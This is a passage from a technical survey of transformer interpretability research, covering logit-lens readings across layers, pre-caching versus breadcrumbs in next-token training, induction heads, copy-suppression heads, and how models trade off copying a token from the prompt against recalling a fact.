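This seems to conflict with the claim in *interpreting GPT* that the model converts its input immediately. The top-five cutoff can't explain the disagreement, because in GPT-2 the current token often ranked far below the top five after the first layer. GPT-2 and Gemma both have tied embeddings and residual connections, and both learned to predict the next token, so these features evidently don't determine how long the current token stays readable.

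Lys and colleagues suspected that the lingering current token interferes with the prediction, and tested this by weakening what the residual stream carries forward:

h_ℓ = α · h_{ℓ−1} + layer output

An ordinary model has α = 1, which leaves the residual stream at full strength. The experiments used small GPT-2-style models with 12 layers and 150 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. Setting α to zero made training worse because it also cuts the direct gradient path, so the experiments used values above zero. One version weakened the stream at a single layer, testing each of the 12 in turn, and only the first layer gave a consistent improvement. In another version, the model learned during training where to weaken the stream, and it did so at the end of the network.

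The learned version beat the ordinary model on all four benchmarks, but only by between 0.29 points (Wikitext, 28.46 to 28.75) and 0.76 points (OpenWebText, 34.74 to 35.50). The fixed version gained between 0.10 and 0.39 points. Differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs. A lower α also weakens everything in the stream, including useful context, so even a large gain wouldn't prove that the current token was the problem. The improvement at the first layer is the best evidence for interference, because the stream carries little besides the current token there.

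### Refining a guess step by step

Many researchers describe the layers as refining a guess. In this hypothesis, called iterative inference, each layer moves the residual stream slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If it's right, neither any single layer nor the exact order of the layers should matter much. In the two-dimensional model without the turn, removing any one layer leaves the state at (0.5, 2.25), and the output is still B. In the version with the turn, removing layer 3 leaves the state at (1, −0.25), and the output changes to A.

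In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, then compared the predictions with those of the intact models on a million tokens of text. Swapping did less damage than deleting. With two exceptions, the altered models kept between 72 and 95 per cent of the original accuracy. Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions, and so did swapping the last two layers in Pythia.

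The middle layers therefore behave more like the model without the turn. If a layer made a large turn for a later one to undo, it would be hard to delete safely. A turn spread over many layers could survive this deletion test, though, because each layer would contribute only a small part. Some of GPT-2's robustness may also come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

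Other measurements by Lad and colleagues fit the refinement hypothesis less well. When they applied a logit lens to every layer, the readings barely approached the final prediction in the first half of the network. They proposed four stages instead:

| Stage | Main work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins nearby tokens into words and names | Attention favours the last five tokens; deleting the first layer ruins the output |
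| Feature engineering | Builds up information about the context | Logit-lens readings make little progress towards the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns that information into next-token guesses | Readings approach the final prediction; prediction neurons become common |
| Residual sharpening | Removes information that would disturb the prediction | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons |

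A prediction neuron is a unit in the feed-forward part of a layer that strongly raises the scores of a few tokens, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers them. Researchers found both kinds by multiplying each neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix, without running a lens on any text. Prediction neurons began to appear around the middle of the network and were most common about 85 per cent of the way up. This is good evidence for the shared-directions argument, because these neurons write directly along the unembedding's directions well below the last layer.

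"Ensembling" means that many neurons contribute to one guess. To test this, researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from neuron activity whether the next token would end in "ing". Classifiers that used a group of neurons did better than those that used a single neuron, and some were more accurate than the model's top prediction.

The guess can also become less certain in the last layers. Lad and colleagues found that in some Pythia models, the readings spread probability over more tokens again near the end, perhaps because suppression neurons reduce overconfidence. A token that leads at layer 28 of 32 could lose its lead this way.

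The stages describe averages over many tokens. The researchers say that the boundaries are fuzzy, that several stages can overlap, and that some kinds of token may follow a different pattern. "Paris" therefore won't necessarily appear exactly halfway up the column above "is".

Csordás and colleagues found a similar division in Llama 3.1 70B, although most of their results rest on ten school-level maths problems. The logit-lens prediction started to approach the final one around the middle of the model, at about the same depth where the layers' relative updates shrank. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what the following layers added, but it still changed the output. We would expect this if each of these layers adjusted the scores largely on its own, as in the sum of terms w_v · u_ℓ.

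### Do harder problems take more layers?

Csordás and colleagues tested whether harder questions need more layers before the guess appears, as they might if the second half of a network mainly adjusts a guess that earlier layers have formed. The models did not use more layers for harder examples, either in maths problems of graded difficulty or in questions that require several facts.

*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test with short family stories. In a two-step story, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the text ends "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The model has to continue with "daughter". There were 100 stories of each length, from two to ten steps. Every answer was a single token, so the researchers could track it through the layers in one column of the logit-lens output.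 They tested several model families, at sizes up to 14 billion parameters.

In every model, the lens gave family words a very high probability from about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Their combined probability then dipped in the last layers of almost all the models. The most striking case was Phi-4-Reasoning on ten-step stories. At intermediate layers, the lens ranked the right answer first in up to half of the stories, but the model's final output was right in only a tenth. That output was often a blank line to fill in, possibly because the model's later training had led it to expect a different format.

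In Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and a few other larger models, the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short stories than for longer, harder ones. In most of the smaller models, it began to emerge at the same layer regardless of length, and their accuracy was poor throughout.

The researchers also used a second method to track where the models used each part of a story. They changed one relation, such as "brother" to "father", ran the model on both versions, and copied a single vector from the original run into the altered one. If the original answer returned, the copied vector carried the relevant information. In longer stories, information about the changed word generally started to spread to later positions at an earlier layer. The models thus seem to use somewhat more of their depth on longer stories, though the researchers call the evidence in pretrained models limited.

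The disagreement with Csordás and colleagues may be due to measurement. The earlier study averaged over all the tokens of an answer and used existing difficulty ratings, and either choice could hide an effect of a few layers. But the family stories are a narrow and artificial task, so the newer result may not hold for ordinary text.

Curth and colleagues also trained GPT-2 and Pythia models further on 1,000 of these stories, computing the loss only on the answer token. When they let all the parameters change, family words became readable through the lens at much earlier layers than before, especially in the larger models, and answers to easy stories appeared at earlier layers than answers to hard ones. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than the training stories. When they trained only small additions to the attention matrices, the models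 kept their language ability, and family words became readable at about the same depth as before.

The guess became readable at quite different depths in both cases, even though the number of layers, the residual connections and the unembedding's role were the same. Curth and colleagues suspect that training also explains why model families of similar design differ so much, with the guess readable earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models. They don't explain what keeps the residual stream aligned with the unembedding in one model and not in another.

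## What prompt positions compute for later ones

A chat program discards the model's predictions at every prompt position except the last, but later positions still use the intermediate vectors that the model computes at earlier ones. The layers at a prompt position therefore both predict the next token and supply information to later positions. The logit lens is used to examine the prediction, but the information for later positions can also affect what appears in its cells.

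### Which vectors later positions read

Attention in layer ℓ works on the residual stream as layer ℓ−1 left it. For position j, this means:

attention output at j = Attention_ℓ( norm(h_1^{ℓ−1}), …, norm(h_j^{ℓ−1}) )

In the running example, layer 20 at "is" can use the vector that layer 19 outputs at "France", but not what layer 20 adds there. Information therefore has to move up at least one layer to reach a later position. If layer 30 of a 48-layer model retrieves "Paris" at "France", layers 31 to 48 can use it at "is". If layer 47 retrieves it, only the attention in layer 48 can move it to "is".

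No attention follows layer 48, so its output vector at one position cannot affect any other position. At "France", that vector is used only to predict the next token, which the prompt already contains. The same is true at every prompt position except the last, where the vector predicts the first token of the reply. For the five-token prompt "The capital of France is", the 48 layers produce 240 vectors, and the layer-48 vectors at the first four positions cannot affect the reply.

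In attention, one learned matrix turns each position's vector into a key, which helps determine how much weight the position receives, and another turns it into a value, which is the content the position passes on. Keys and values are the intermediate results that programs store while they generate text.

### How a later loss trains an earlier position

The last layer's vector at a position affects only the prediction there, so its derivative comes only from the loss at that position. Vectors from earlier layers also affect later positions, so their derivatives include contributions from the losses at those positions. When "Paris" follows "is", the loss at "is" has a derivative with respect to layer 30's output at "France". Training therefore adjusts the computation at "France" to make "Paris" more likely one position later, although the loss at "France" measures only the prediction of "is".

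Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate the two effects by imagining that each position i has its own copy of the parameters, θ_i. If L_j is the loss at position j, the gradient of the total loss is a double sum:

Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂L_j / ∂θ_i

The terms with j = i train a position for its own prediction. The off-diagonal terms, those with j > i, train it to help later positions. The running example has five prediction exercises, which give five terms with j = i and ten off-diagonal terms, though these counts don't measure how large the terms are.

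Response-only instruction tuning excludes the prompt's tokens from the loss, so at every prompt position except the last, gradients come only from later positions. During this part of a chat model's training, the computation at most prompt positions is therefore trained only to help predict the response.

Off-diagonal terms make preparation for later tokens possible, but they don't show that it happens. Wu and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a vector at one position might help with later predictions:

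- **Pre-caching:** the model computes features that are no use for the prediction at that position, because they help later ones.
- **Breadcrumbs:** the model computes features for the prediction at that position, and these happen to help later ones too.

At "France", retrieving "Paris" does little to help predict "is", so it would be pre-caching. Recognizing that the sentence is about a country's capital helps predict both "is" and "Paris", so it would be an example of breadcrumbs.

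To tell pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues used myopic training, which removes the off-diagonal gradient terms. Each position can still read the vectors at earlier positions, but the gradient of its loss is computed with those vectors held constant, so that loss doesn't change how the model computes them. The key and value matrices still learn from it, because Wu and colleagues assign them to the position doing the reading. A myopic model can learn to use breadcrumbs but has no training signal for pre-caching. The myopia gap is the difference between its loss and that of an ordinarily trained model.

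The formal definition says that parameters θ̃ are myopic if they minimize

Σ_i L_i(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ)

over θ, where θ applies at position i and all earlier positions keep θ̃. In other words, no other parameters would predict better at the current position, given what the earlier positions have left. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training reaches such a solution under certain conditions. One condition is a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point. Real language models don't satisfy it, so the proof supports the method only in an idealized case.

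### A task that requires preparation

Wu and colleagues first tested the idea on number sequences that they had designed to reward pre-caching. At each of 64 positions, the model receives a random number x_n and a coin flip z_n, which is 1 with probability p. It has to output

y_n = z_n · [ sin(10x_{n−1}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10}) ] + (1 − z_n) · x_n

If the coin gives 0, the answer is the current number, x_n. If it gives 1, the answer is the sum of the sines of the previous ten numbers. The sine of x_n may therefore be part of any of the next ten answers, but it is never part of the answer at position n.

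In the two-layer models, pre-caching lets layer 1 calculate one sine at each position, so layer 2 only has to collect ten results and add them. Without pre-caching, layer 2 has to collect ten raw numbers and calculate all ten sines in a single feed-forward step, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

| p | Chance that no answer uses a given sine | Loss, myopic training | Loss, ordinary training |
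|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 1.10 | 0.096 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 1.26 | 0.0074 |

Dividing the losses by p makes the rows comparable, and a model that always answers zero scores 1.26. At p = 0.3, the ordinary model solves the task almost perfectly, while the myopic model does only slightly better than always answering zero. Even at p = 0.01, the ordinary model does well, although the answers never use most of the sines.

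The researchers also used linear probes, simple models trained to recover a quantity from a vector, to look for the sines inside the ordinary model. After layer 1, the vector at position n contained sin(10x_n) but not the sines for earlier numbers, as expected if the model was pre-caching. The probes could not have calculated the sine themselves, because x_n and sin(10x_n) have almost no linear relationship.

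The task shows that transformers can learn to pre-cache, but not how much they do so on ordinary text, where the features that predict the next word may be useful at later positions anyway.

### Results for GPT-2 and Pythia

For ordinary text, Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of web text.

| Model | Average loss |
|---|---|
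| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, so the myopic model gives the actual next token about 11 per cent less probability on average (geometric mean). Access to earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one. The myopic model therefore gets about 94 per cent of the benefit of context without any training signal for pre-caching, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation at this scale.

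Even with a small gap, the ordinary model might sacrifice a lot of accuracy at each position to prepare for later ones and then gain it all back. The locally myopic model tests this. It learns only to predict the next token, and it takes its vectors for earlier positions from a frozen copy of the ordinary model. If the ordinary model were sacrificing a lot of accuracy, the locally myopic model should predict much better, but its loss was only 0.02 lower.

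The gap also depended on position. On text from books, the myopic model did better than the ordinary one at the start of a sequence, where there is little context, but soon fell behind as the context grew. All the sequences were limited to 64 tokens. Longer texts might give a larger gap, since there would be more later positions to prepare for, but the experiments didn't test this.

Wu and colleagues then compared both kinds of training on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using 10 million 64-token sequences. From 70 million parameters up, the gap between the two grew with model size, and the researchers consider pre-caching no longer negligible at 2.8 billion.

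The Pythia result is harder to interpret than the GPT-2 one because the Pythia models started from pretrained parameters. The dataset was too small to train the larger ones from scratch. Pretraining had already included the off-diagonal terms, so the myopic models may have had to unlearn pre-caching, which could explain part of the gap. None of the later studies below repeated myopic training on a newer model, so the trend beyond 2.8 billion parameters is unknown.

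### Reading several tokens from one vector

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to read tokens beyond the next one from a single vector. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". They copied the vector at "in" from one layer into the same layer of a run on an unrelated prompt, then checked whether that run continued with the same words. Their best method used an artificial prompt of ten vectors, trained to bring out the information about later tokens.

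| Method | Next token | Second token | Third token | Fourth token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| Generic written prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Linear map to a later last-layer vector | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |

Each figure is the percentage of cases in which a method's top token matched GPT-J's own, measured at that method's best layer. A baseline using only token-pair frequencies scored 20.1 per cent for the second token.

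The first two rows overstate what the vector contains. To test the second token, the researchers gave the unrelated run the first one, so the model only had to follow "New" with "York". For the fourth token, it had three words of the real continuation, which would explain why the generic prompt's scores rise with distance. The linear map used only the vector, and its accuracy fell with distance, as we would expect if the information were fading.

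The test set also contained only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably made the later tokens easier to predict too. Still, the linear map beat the baseline on the second token, so the vectors contained some information about text further ahead. Multi-token names such as "New York" gave similar or slightly lower scores than the test set as a whole, so the effect was not limited to such names.

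With the trained prompt, accuracy on the next token peaked at the last layer, but accuracy on later tokens peaked in the middle layers. A middle layer can therefore be a better source than the last layer for predicting tokens beyond the next one.

Pal and colleagues tested only GPT-J. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) ran a related test on models from the newer Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained linear probes on ordinary text and found that accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, probes at every layer did no better than guessing from overall token frequencies. In ordinary text, a single vector seems to carry little information about specific tokens that far ahead.

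Neither study separates pre-caching from breadcrumbs. A feature for New York City helps predict "New" and then "York", so its presence at "in" doesn't require any training for the later token.

### How far ahead depends on the task

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) asked how much the whole prompt's computation reveals about later outputs. They took the vectors at all prompt positions from every layer except the last, because last-layer vectors at those positions don't affect later ones. A separate network compressed these vectors into one of a limited number of codes. The researchers did the same for the last-layer vector at each generated position, then measured the mutual information between the prompt codes and the output codes.

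The models used the GPT-3 Small design and learned two artificial tasks. When they continued sequences that follow a formal grammar, the prompt's computation was most informative about the first generated token. Ten tokens later, the mutual information had dropped to about a fifth of its value at that token. When the models found a path through a random graph from a fixed start to a fixed goal, the mutual information stayed comparatively high along the path. For paths with two intermediate nodes, the prompt's computation was more informative about the second than the first.

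The researchers mention two possible explanations. The model may work backwards from the goal, or the second node may be less uncertain once the model has the list of connections.

Every graph had two correct paths and one decoy. When a model found one correct path, its prompt vectors contained more information about the other correct path than about the decoy. With ordinary next-token training, the ratio was 7.6 for short paths and 1.45 for long ones. Prompt vectors can evidently contain information about words the model never outputs.

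These results show that next-token training can produce vectors that contain information about distant outputs when the task requires it. But mutual information doesn't show that the model uses that information, and the researchers treat it only as a way to make comparisons within each task. They did not measure the horizon on natural text.

### Rhymes

In a rhyming couplet, the last word of the second line depends on a word in the first line much more than most of the words in between do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied the internal computations of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found evidence that it selects likely rhyme words at the line break, before it writes the second line, and then chooses other words to lead up to them.

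This study was qualitative, covered one model, and required training an additional network to imitate parts of that model. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler method called steering, which adds a chosen vector to the residual stream. Steering could change the rhyme in many models, for example to words ending in "-ight". According to Ma and Rui, these experiments showed that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters hold the rhyme information at the last word of the first line, not at the line break as in Claude.

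Ma and Rui compared the line break with the first word of the new line, using prompts such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," followed by a line break. They first trained linear probes to predict the rhyme word from the vector at each position. In the largest model of each family, the line-break probes clearly outperformed the first-word probes, and the difference tended to grow with model size.

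A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also replaced the vector at the line break with one from a run in which the first line ended in "fear". They then checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear".

In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the vector at the line break worked in up to 63 per cent of samples, with the best results at layer 33 of 62. Replacing the vector at the rhyme word itself worked well in the early layers but much less well from about layer 30. Around that depth, five attention heads (parallel units within a layer's attention) copied most of the relevant information from the rhyme word to the line break. In every other model tested, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the vector at the line break had almost no effect, and the model continued to draw on the rhyme word.

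The finding in Claude has therefore been hard to reproduce, because only one of the 14 open models in this study used the line break in a similar way. The exact size of the 63 per cent figure is uncertain, since it comes from five pairs of prompts with rates from 40 to 90 per cent, but the contrast with the other models is large. The study also shows that a probe can find information a model hardly uses, as it did with the rhyme information at the line break in Llama-3.1-70B.

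In Gemma, the line break is a plausible case of pre-caching, since knowing the rhyme usually does little to help predict the first word of the new line. A myopic version of the model would allow a more direct test.

### Late layers contribute little to later tokens

All layers but the last can pass information to later positions. Csordás and colleagues found that the second half of Llama 3.1 70B mainly adjusts the current prediction. To measure how much these layers also help later tokens, they skipped one layer at a time, only at positions up to a chosen point in the text, and recorded the changes at the positions after that point.

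Skipping a layer in the first half could considerably change the computation at later positions, while skipping one in the second half had almost no effect there, apart from a few layers at the very top. The second-half layers still mattered a great deal for predictions at the same position.

The same pattern appeared in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1, and in the 70B chat version, where all layers mattered somewhat more for later tokens. It was weaker in Qwen3 8B and 14B. Qwen3 32B also had late layers with little effect on later tokens, but its early layers seemed to build up information separately at each position, and later positions began to combine it only around layer 40 of 64. The examples were maths problems, so ordinary prose could give different results.

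Skipping a layer removes only what that layer added, so the vector still contains everything from the layers below. The experiment shows that late layers add little that later positions use, but those positions could still be reading information from the early layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues replaced a position's entire vector with an average one. On an arithmetic problem, this changed the answer in the first half of the model but had little effect in the second half.

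The rhyme experiments don't fit this pattern neatly. Ma and Rui report that in Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the vector at the rhyme word still changed the rhyme when they did it in later layers. The tasks may explain the difference, because the model needs the rhyme several tokens after the line break, while it can gather the numbers in an arithmetic problem as soon as the answer begins.

Predicting the prompt may also leave less capacity for preparing the answer. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers on maths problems, with and without the question in the loss. When the loss excluded the question, the models used more of their layers to process the answer, and accuracy on one set of longer problems rose from 41 to 48 per cent. They suggest that questions are hard to predict and that trying to predict them uses up layers. The layer comparison used only a few examples, and fine-tuning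 a pretrained Llama model on answers alone had no such effect.

### What a prompt cell can contain

A cell above a prompt token may reflect the current token, a guess at the next one, or information for later positions. In their Colosseum prompt, Lincroft and colleagues found "Rome" above "um" at layer 40, halfway up the model and close to the depth beyond which layers contribute little to later tokens. This "Rome" may be information for later positions, because the model didn't output it until the end of the prompt.

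We can't tell from the cell whether later positions used this information. "Rome" may reflect pre-caching, or it may be part of how the model represents the Colosseum for its next prediction. A researcher could replace the vector at "um" with one from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and check whether the final answer changes to "Paris". If it does, later positions must use something in the vector at that position, though not necessarily the part the lens displays as "Rome".

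Information stored for later positions can also fail to show up in the lens output. Later positions read a vector through the key and value matrices, which can pick out any direction, so the information need not lie along the unembedding's directions. In the number task, the vector after layer 1 contained a sine that was neither the input nor the answer at that position. A language model could also store something useful at "France" while the cell shows an unrelated word or a fragment of code. The Jacobian lens is one attempt to get around this problem, using a vector's average effect on final-layer vectors.

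The risk of misreading a cell depends on its layer. In the top row, the vector at a prompt position is used only for the prediction there, so the cell can't contain information that later positions use. In the rest of the upper half, the layers mostly work on the current prediction, at least in the Llama models. In the lower half, a strange token in a cell is weak evidence that the model is making a strange prediction.

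## When the next token repeats an earlier one

In the prompt "Paris is crowded in August. The capital of France is", the model can copy "Paris" from the first sentence instead of recalling it from training. A copied token can't stand out in a position's column of the logit-lens table until attention has moved it to that position, so copying affects both which tokens the table shows and the layers where they appear.

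### How an induction head copies

Much of the research on copying concerns induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines them by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the attended token's score. The tokens are random so that the model can't have learned the sequence in training.

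Take the sequence A B C A B, where each letter is a different random token. If the pattern repeats, C comes next. Two heads in different layers produce this guess:

1. The first head attends from each position to the one before it and adds a record of the token it finds there. At C, it records that B came before.
2. The second head, the induction head, works in a later layer. At the second B, it searches the earlier positions for a record of B, finds one at C, and raises the score of C.

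| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Record from the first head | none | A came before | B came before | C came before | A came before |
| Token the second head promotes | none | none | none | B | C |

The search is an ordinary attention step. Suppose the match gives position 3 an attention score of 5 and the other four positions score 0. Softmax turns these scores into weights, and position 3 gets a weight of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 4), or about 0.97. Almost everything the head adds at the second B therefore comes from C.

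C cannot stand out in the lens before the second head acts. The vector at the second B starts with information about B alone, and only attention can bring in information about C. In the first layer, the vector at C contains nothing about B, so a head at the second B cannot find C by matching on B. It could spread its attention over all the earlier tokens, but that would raise A as much as C. A head that always copied from two places back would copy C here, but it would fail if the repeated stretch had a different length. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives the same reason why the task needs two attention layers. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer ones.

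With real words, C may also be a common continuation of B. The lens could then show C earlier, but the prediction would come from training, not from the prompt.

Large models have many induction heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) measured how much attention each head in Llama-3-8B gave to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. About 30 of the model's 1,024 heads (3 per cent) scored at least 0.3 out of 1, some as high as 0.98. These heads were in various layers, so a copied token's score can build up across several layers. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, but only 4 in models with a separate component for copying. This suggests that ordinary models develop the other heads because they have no dedicated way to copy.

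Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second type of induction head that copies whole words or concepts instead of single tokens. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text instead of repeating it exactly. A logit-lens cell that shows a synonym of an earlier word may therefore also reflect copying.

### Late copies in GPT-2

*interpreting GPT* tested copying on a text that contains "when people say plasma" twice, first in a sentence about a state of matter and again at the end. In the column above the second "say", "plasma" ranked low until the last few layers, where it became GPT-2's top prediction.

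This surprised nostalgebraist, because a simple rule for continuing repeated text would have given the answer. nostalgebraist concludes that the model keeps enough information about "plasma" to copy it, but retrieves that information only at the end. The lens can't confirm when this retrieval happens, because an earlier head may have copied the word in directions that the unembedding doesn't use, and the last layers may only have turned it into a high score.

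In the column above the first "plasma", the word itself held its rank unusually well. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later layers can copy them. Something like this has to happen, because a later head can copy "plasma" only if the word's identity survives until then in some form, at its own position or another.

The post also gives a counterexample to the idea that surprising tokens keep a high rank. When "G" and "PT" first appeared in the GPT-3 abstract, the model had no earlier copy to use, yet they were no better preserved than their neighbours. nostalgebraist added that the standard for "well preserved" was a wild guess. The model may still keep surprising tokens available in directions that the lens doesn't show.

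Another example in the post used text that kept repeating itself exactly, as GPT-2's own output sometimes does. Even after several repetitions, the lens showed the repeated pattern only in the upper half of the network. Induction heads are a plausible explanation, since each repetition gives a head more matches to attend to but doesn't move the head to an earlier layer.

### Finding an answer in several documents

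In a longer prompt, the answer may be far from the position where the model must predict it. In *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, Kongmanee (2025) gave GPT-2 questions together with several documents, one of which contained the answer. Kongmanee varied the number of documents and where the relevant one appeared. For each prompt, the study used the logit lens to find the first layer where the correct answer ranked top and the layer from which it stayed there.

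The gap between the layer where the correct answer first appeared and the layer where it settled was smallest, on average, when the relevant document came first or last. When the document was in the middle of a long prompt, the answer first appeared at a similar depth but took many more layers to settle. Accuracy was highest when the document was at either end.

Kongmanee concludes that the model needs more refinement when the answer is in the middle. A wrong name from another document could produce the same gap by briefly ranking above the right one. The study covers only one small model and doesn't separate copied answers from those GPT-2 learned in training. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat the first correct cell as the point where the prediction becomes final.

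### Heads that suppress copies

Repeating an earlier word is often a mistake. After "All's fair in love and", a model that copies too readily will predict "love" again. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes an attention head in the eleventh of GPT-2 small's twelve layers that counteracts this copying. When earlier layers predict "love", the head attends back to the first "love" and lowers the score for "love" as the next word, which leaves more probability for "war".

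The researchers looked at the cases in ordinary web text where this head reduced the loss most. In 80 per cent of the cases they sampled, three things were true of a token from earlier in the text:

- The logit lens ranked it among the top ten predictions just before the head acted.
- It was one of the two tokens that the head attended to most.
- It was among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most.

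When the head was restricted to copy suppression, it kept 76.9 per cent of its direct effect on the model's output.

This is also good evidence that later layers use the predictions that the lens reads. The head's attention depends partly on how far the residual stream points along the unembedding vector of the predicted token, which is what the lens measures. But other directions also affect the head's attention, and Pythia models show only weaker signs of copy suppression.

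A copied token can thus rank first for several layers and then fall in rank near the end. A reader might mistake "love" in such a column for noise, although it was a real candidate that a later head suppressed.

Copying and suppression also develop at different times. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tested Pythia models on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where "Mary" is the right continuation. Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model favoured the right name over the repeated one in only 32 per cent of cases. Its loss on general text fell throughout this period.

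At that point in training, the head that suppresses the repeated name in the finished model gave that name's second mention less than 1 per cent of its attention. The researchers then put the head's final parameters into the early model. Across three model sizes, this produced 35 to 68 per cent of the improvement that the rest of training would bring.

The copying heads can keep working after the model learns to give the right answer. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) reports that heads favouring a copied answer had as large an effect late in training as much earlier, even though other heads had come to control the output. The middle layers can therefore predict a wrong, copied token even when the final prediction is correct.

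### When copying and recall disagree

In the longer Paris prompt, copying and recall give the same answer. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts where the two answers differ, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Copying gives "Google", and recall gives "Apple". GPT-2 small favoured the copied answer in 96 per cent of 10,000 prompts.

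At the last position, the lens scores of both answers rose from below 1 in the early layers to around 15 at the end. After the fifth of twelve layers, the copied answer scored clearly higher than the other. On average, copying becomes visible around the middle of GPT-2 small, much earlier than in the "plasma" example.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiment and found that, without the false statement, GPT-2 ranked the true answer first in only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. It therefore had no reliable fact to recall in almost half of them. After they filtered the prompts, the copied answer still won about 95 per cent of the time.

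It won only about half the time when the prompt used a question ("What company developed iPhone?") instead of repeating the sentence. This set of prompts was somewhat different, but the drop is large. The drop fits the induction account, because a head that matches earlier tokens has less to match when the wording changes.

Dotsinski and colleagues also tested a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, which still copied the false answer in about 85 per cent of prompts. The lens showed almost no sign of either answer in the first 15 of the model's 32 layers, then both scores rose slowly until layer 20. About half of each answer's final score came from the last layer alone. Because both scores jumped there, and adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, the jump doesn't show that the last layer determined which answer the model gave.

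The researchers also disabled the head that seemed to contribute most to copying, but this had only a small effect. They suggest that either the lens misses the relevant heads in this model or many heads share the copying. The closely related Llama-3-8B has roughly 30 induction heads, which makes the second explanation plausible, though both could be true.

Some heads seem to support recall when they only suppress copying. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested heads that had favoured the true answer in these experiments by replacing the false statement in the prompt with a true one. The researchers then multiplied the heads' attention to the stated answer by ten, which should have done no harm if the heads supported facts. Instead, GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B gave the true answer less than 70 per cent of the time, because the heads lowered the score of whatever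 answer the prompt stated, true or false.

Whether a model repeats a token also depends on how the prompt mentions it. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, tested three models with one to two billion parameters on questions they could answer from memory. The models usually copied a false answer when a sentence stated it as a fact about the subject, but usually didn't copy it from a vague sentence, such as one listing it as an entry in official logs.

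The researchers then computed the average difference between the models' vectors for relevant and irrelevant sentences, and added multiples of it to the residual stream. A multiple of 3 was enough to induce copying, while restoring recall took a multiple of 30 and made the output less fluent. They conclude that copying is easier to induce, but this refers to the size of the multiple rather than how often the method worked. On one set of questions, the best success rate for Gemma2-2B was 34 per cent for copying and 66 per cent for recall.

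### Telling a copied token from a recalled one

To tell whether a column shows a copied token, we can change the earlier occurrence and run the model again. Swapping the token in the next position never affects the column, because of the causal mask, but swapping an earlier token can. For the prompt that ends "The capital of France is", we would expect these readings in the last column:

| First sentence | If the model only copies | If the model only recalls |
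|---|---|---|
| Paris is crowded in August. | Paris | Paris |
| London is crowded in August. | London | Paris |
| It is crowded in August. | something else | Paris |

The replacement should have as many tokens as the original, so that the columns line up.

In practice, a model may do some of both, and the top-ranked token can hide this. A better measure is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "London" at each layer. Call this difference D_P when the prompt mentions Paris and D_L when it mentions London. If recall adds r to the difference, and copying adds c in favour of whichever city the prompt mentions, then:

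D_P = r + c and D_L = r − c

so c = (D_P − D_L)/2 and r = (D_P + D_L)/2. Here is an example with made-up scores for a model with 32 layers:

| Layer | D_P | D_L | Copying (c) | Recall (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
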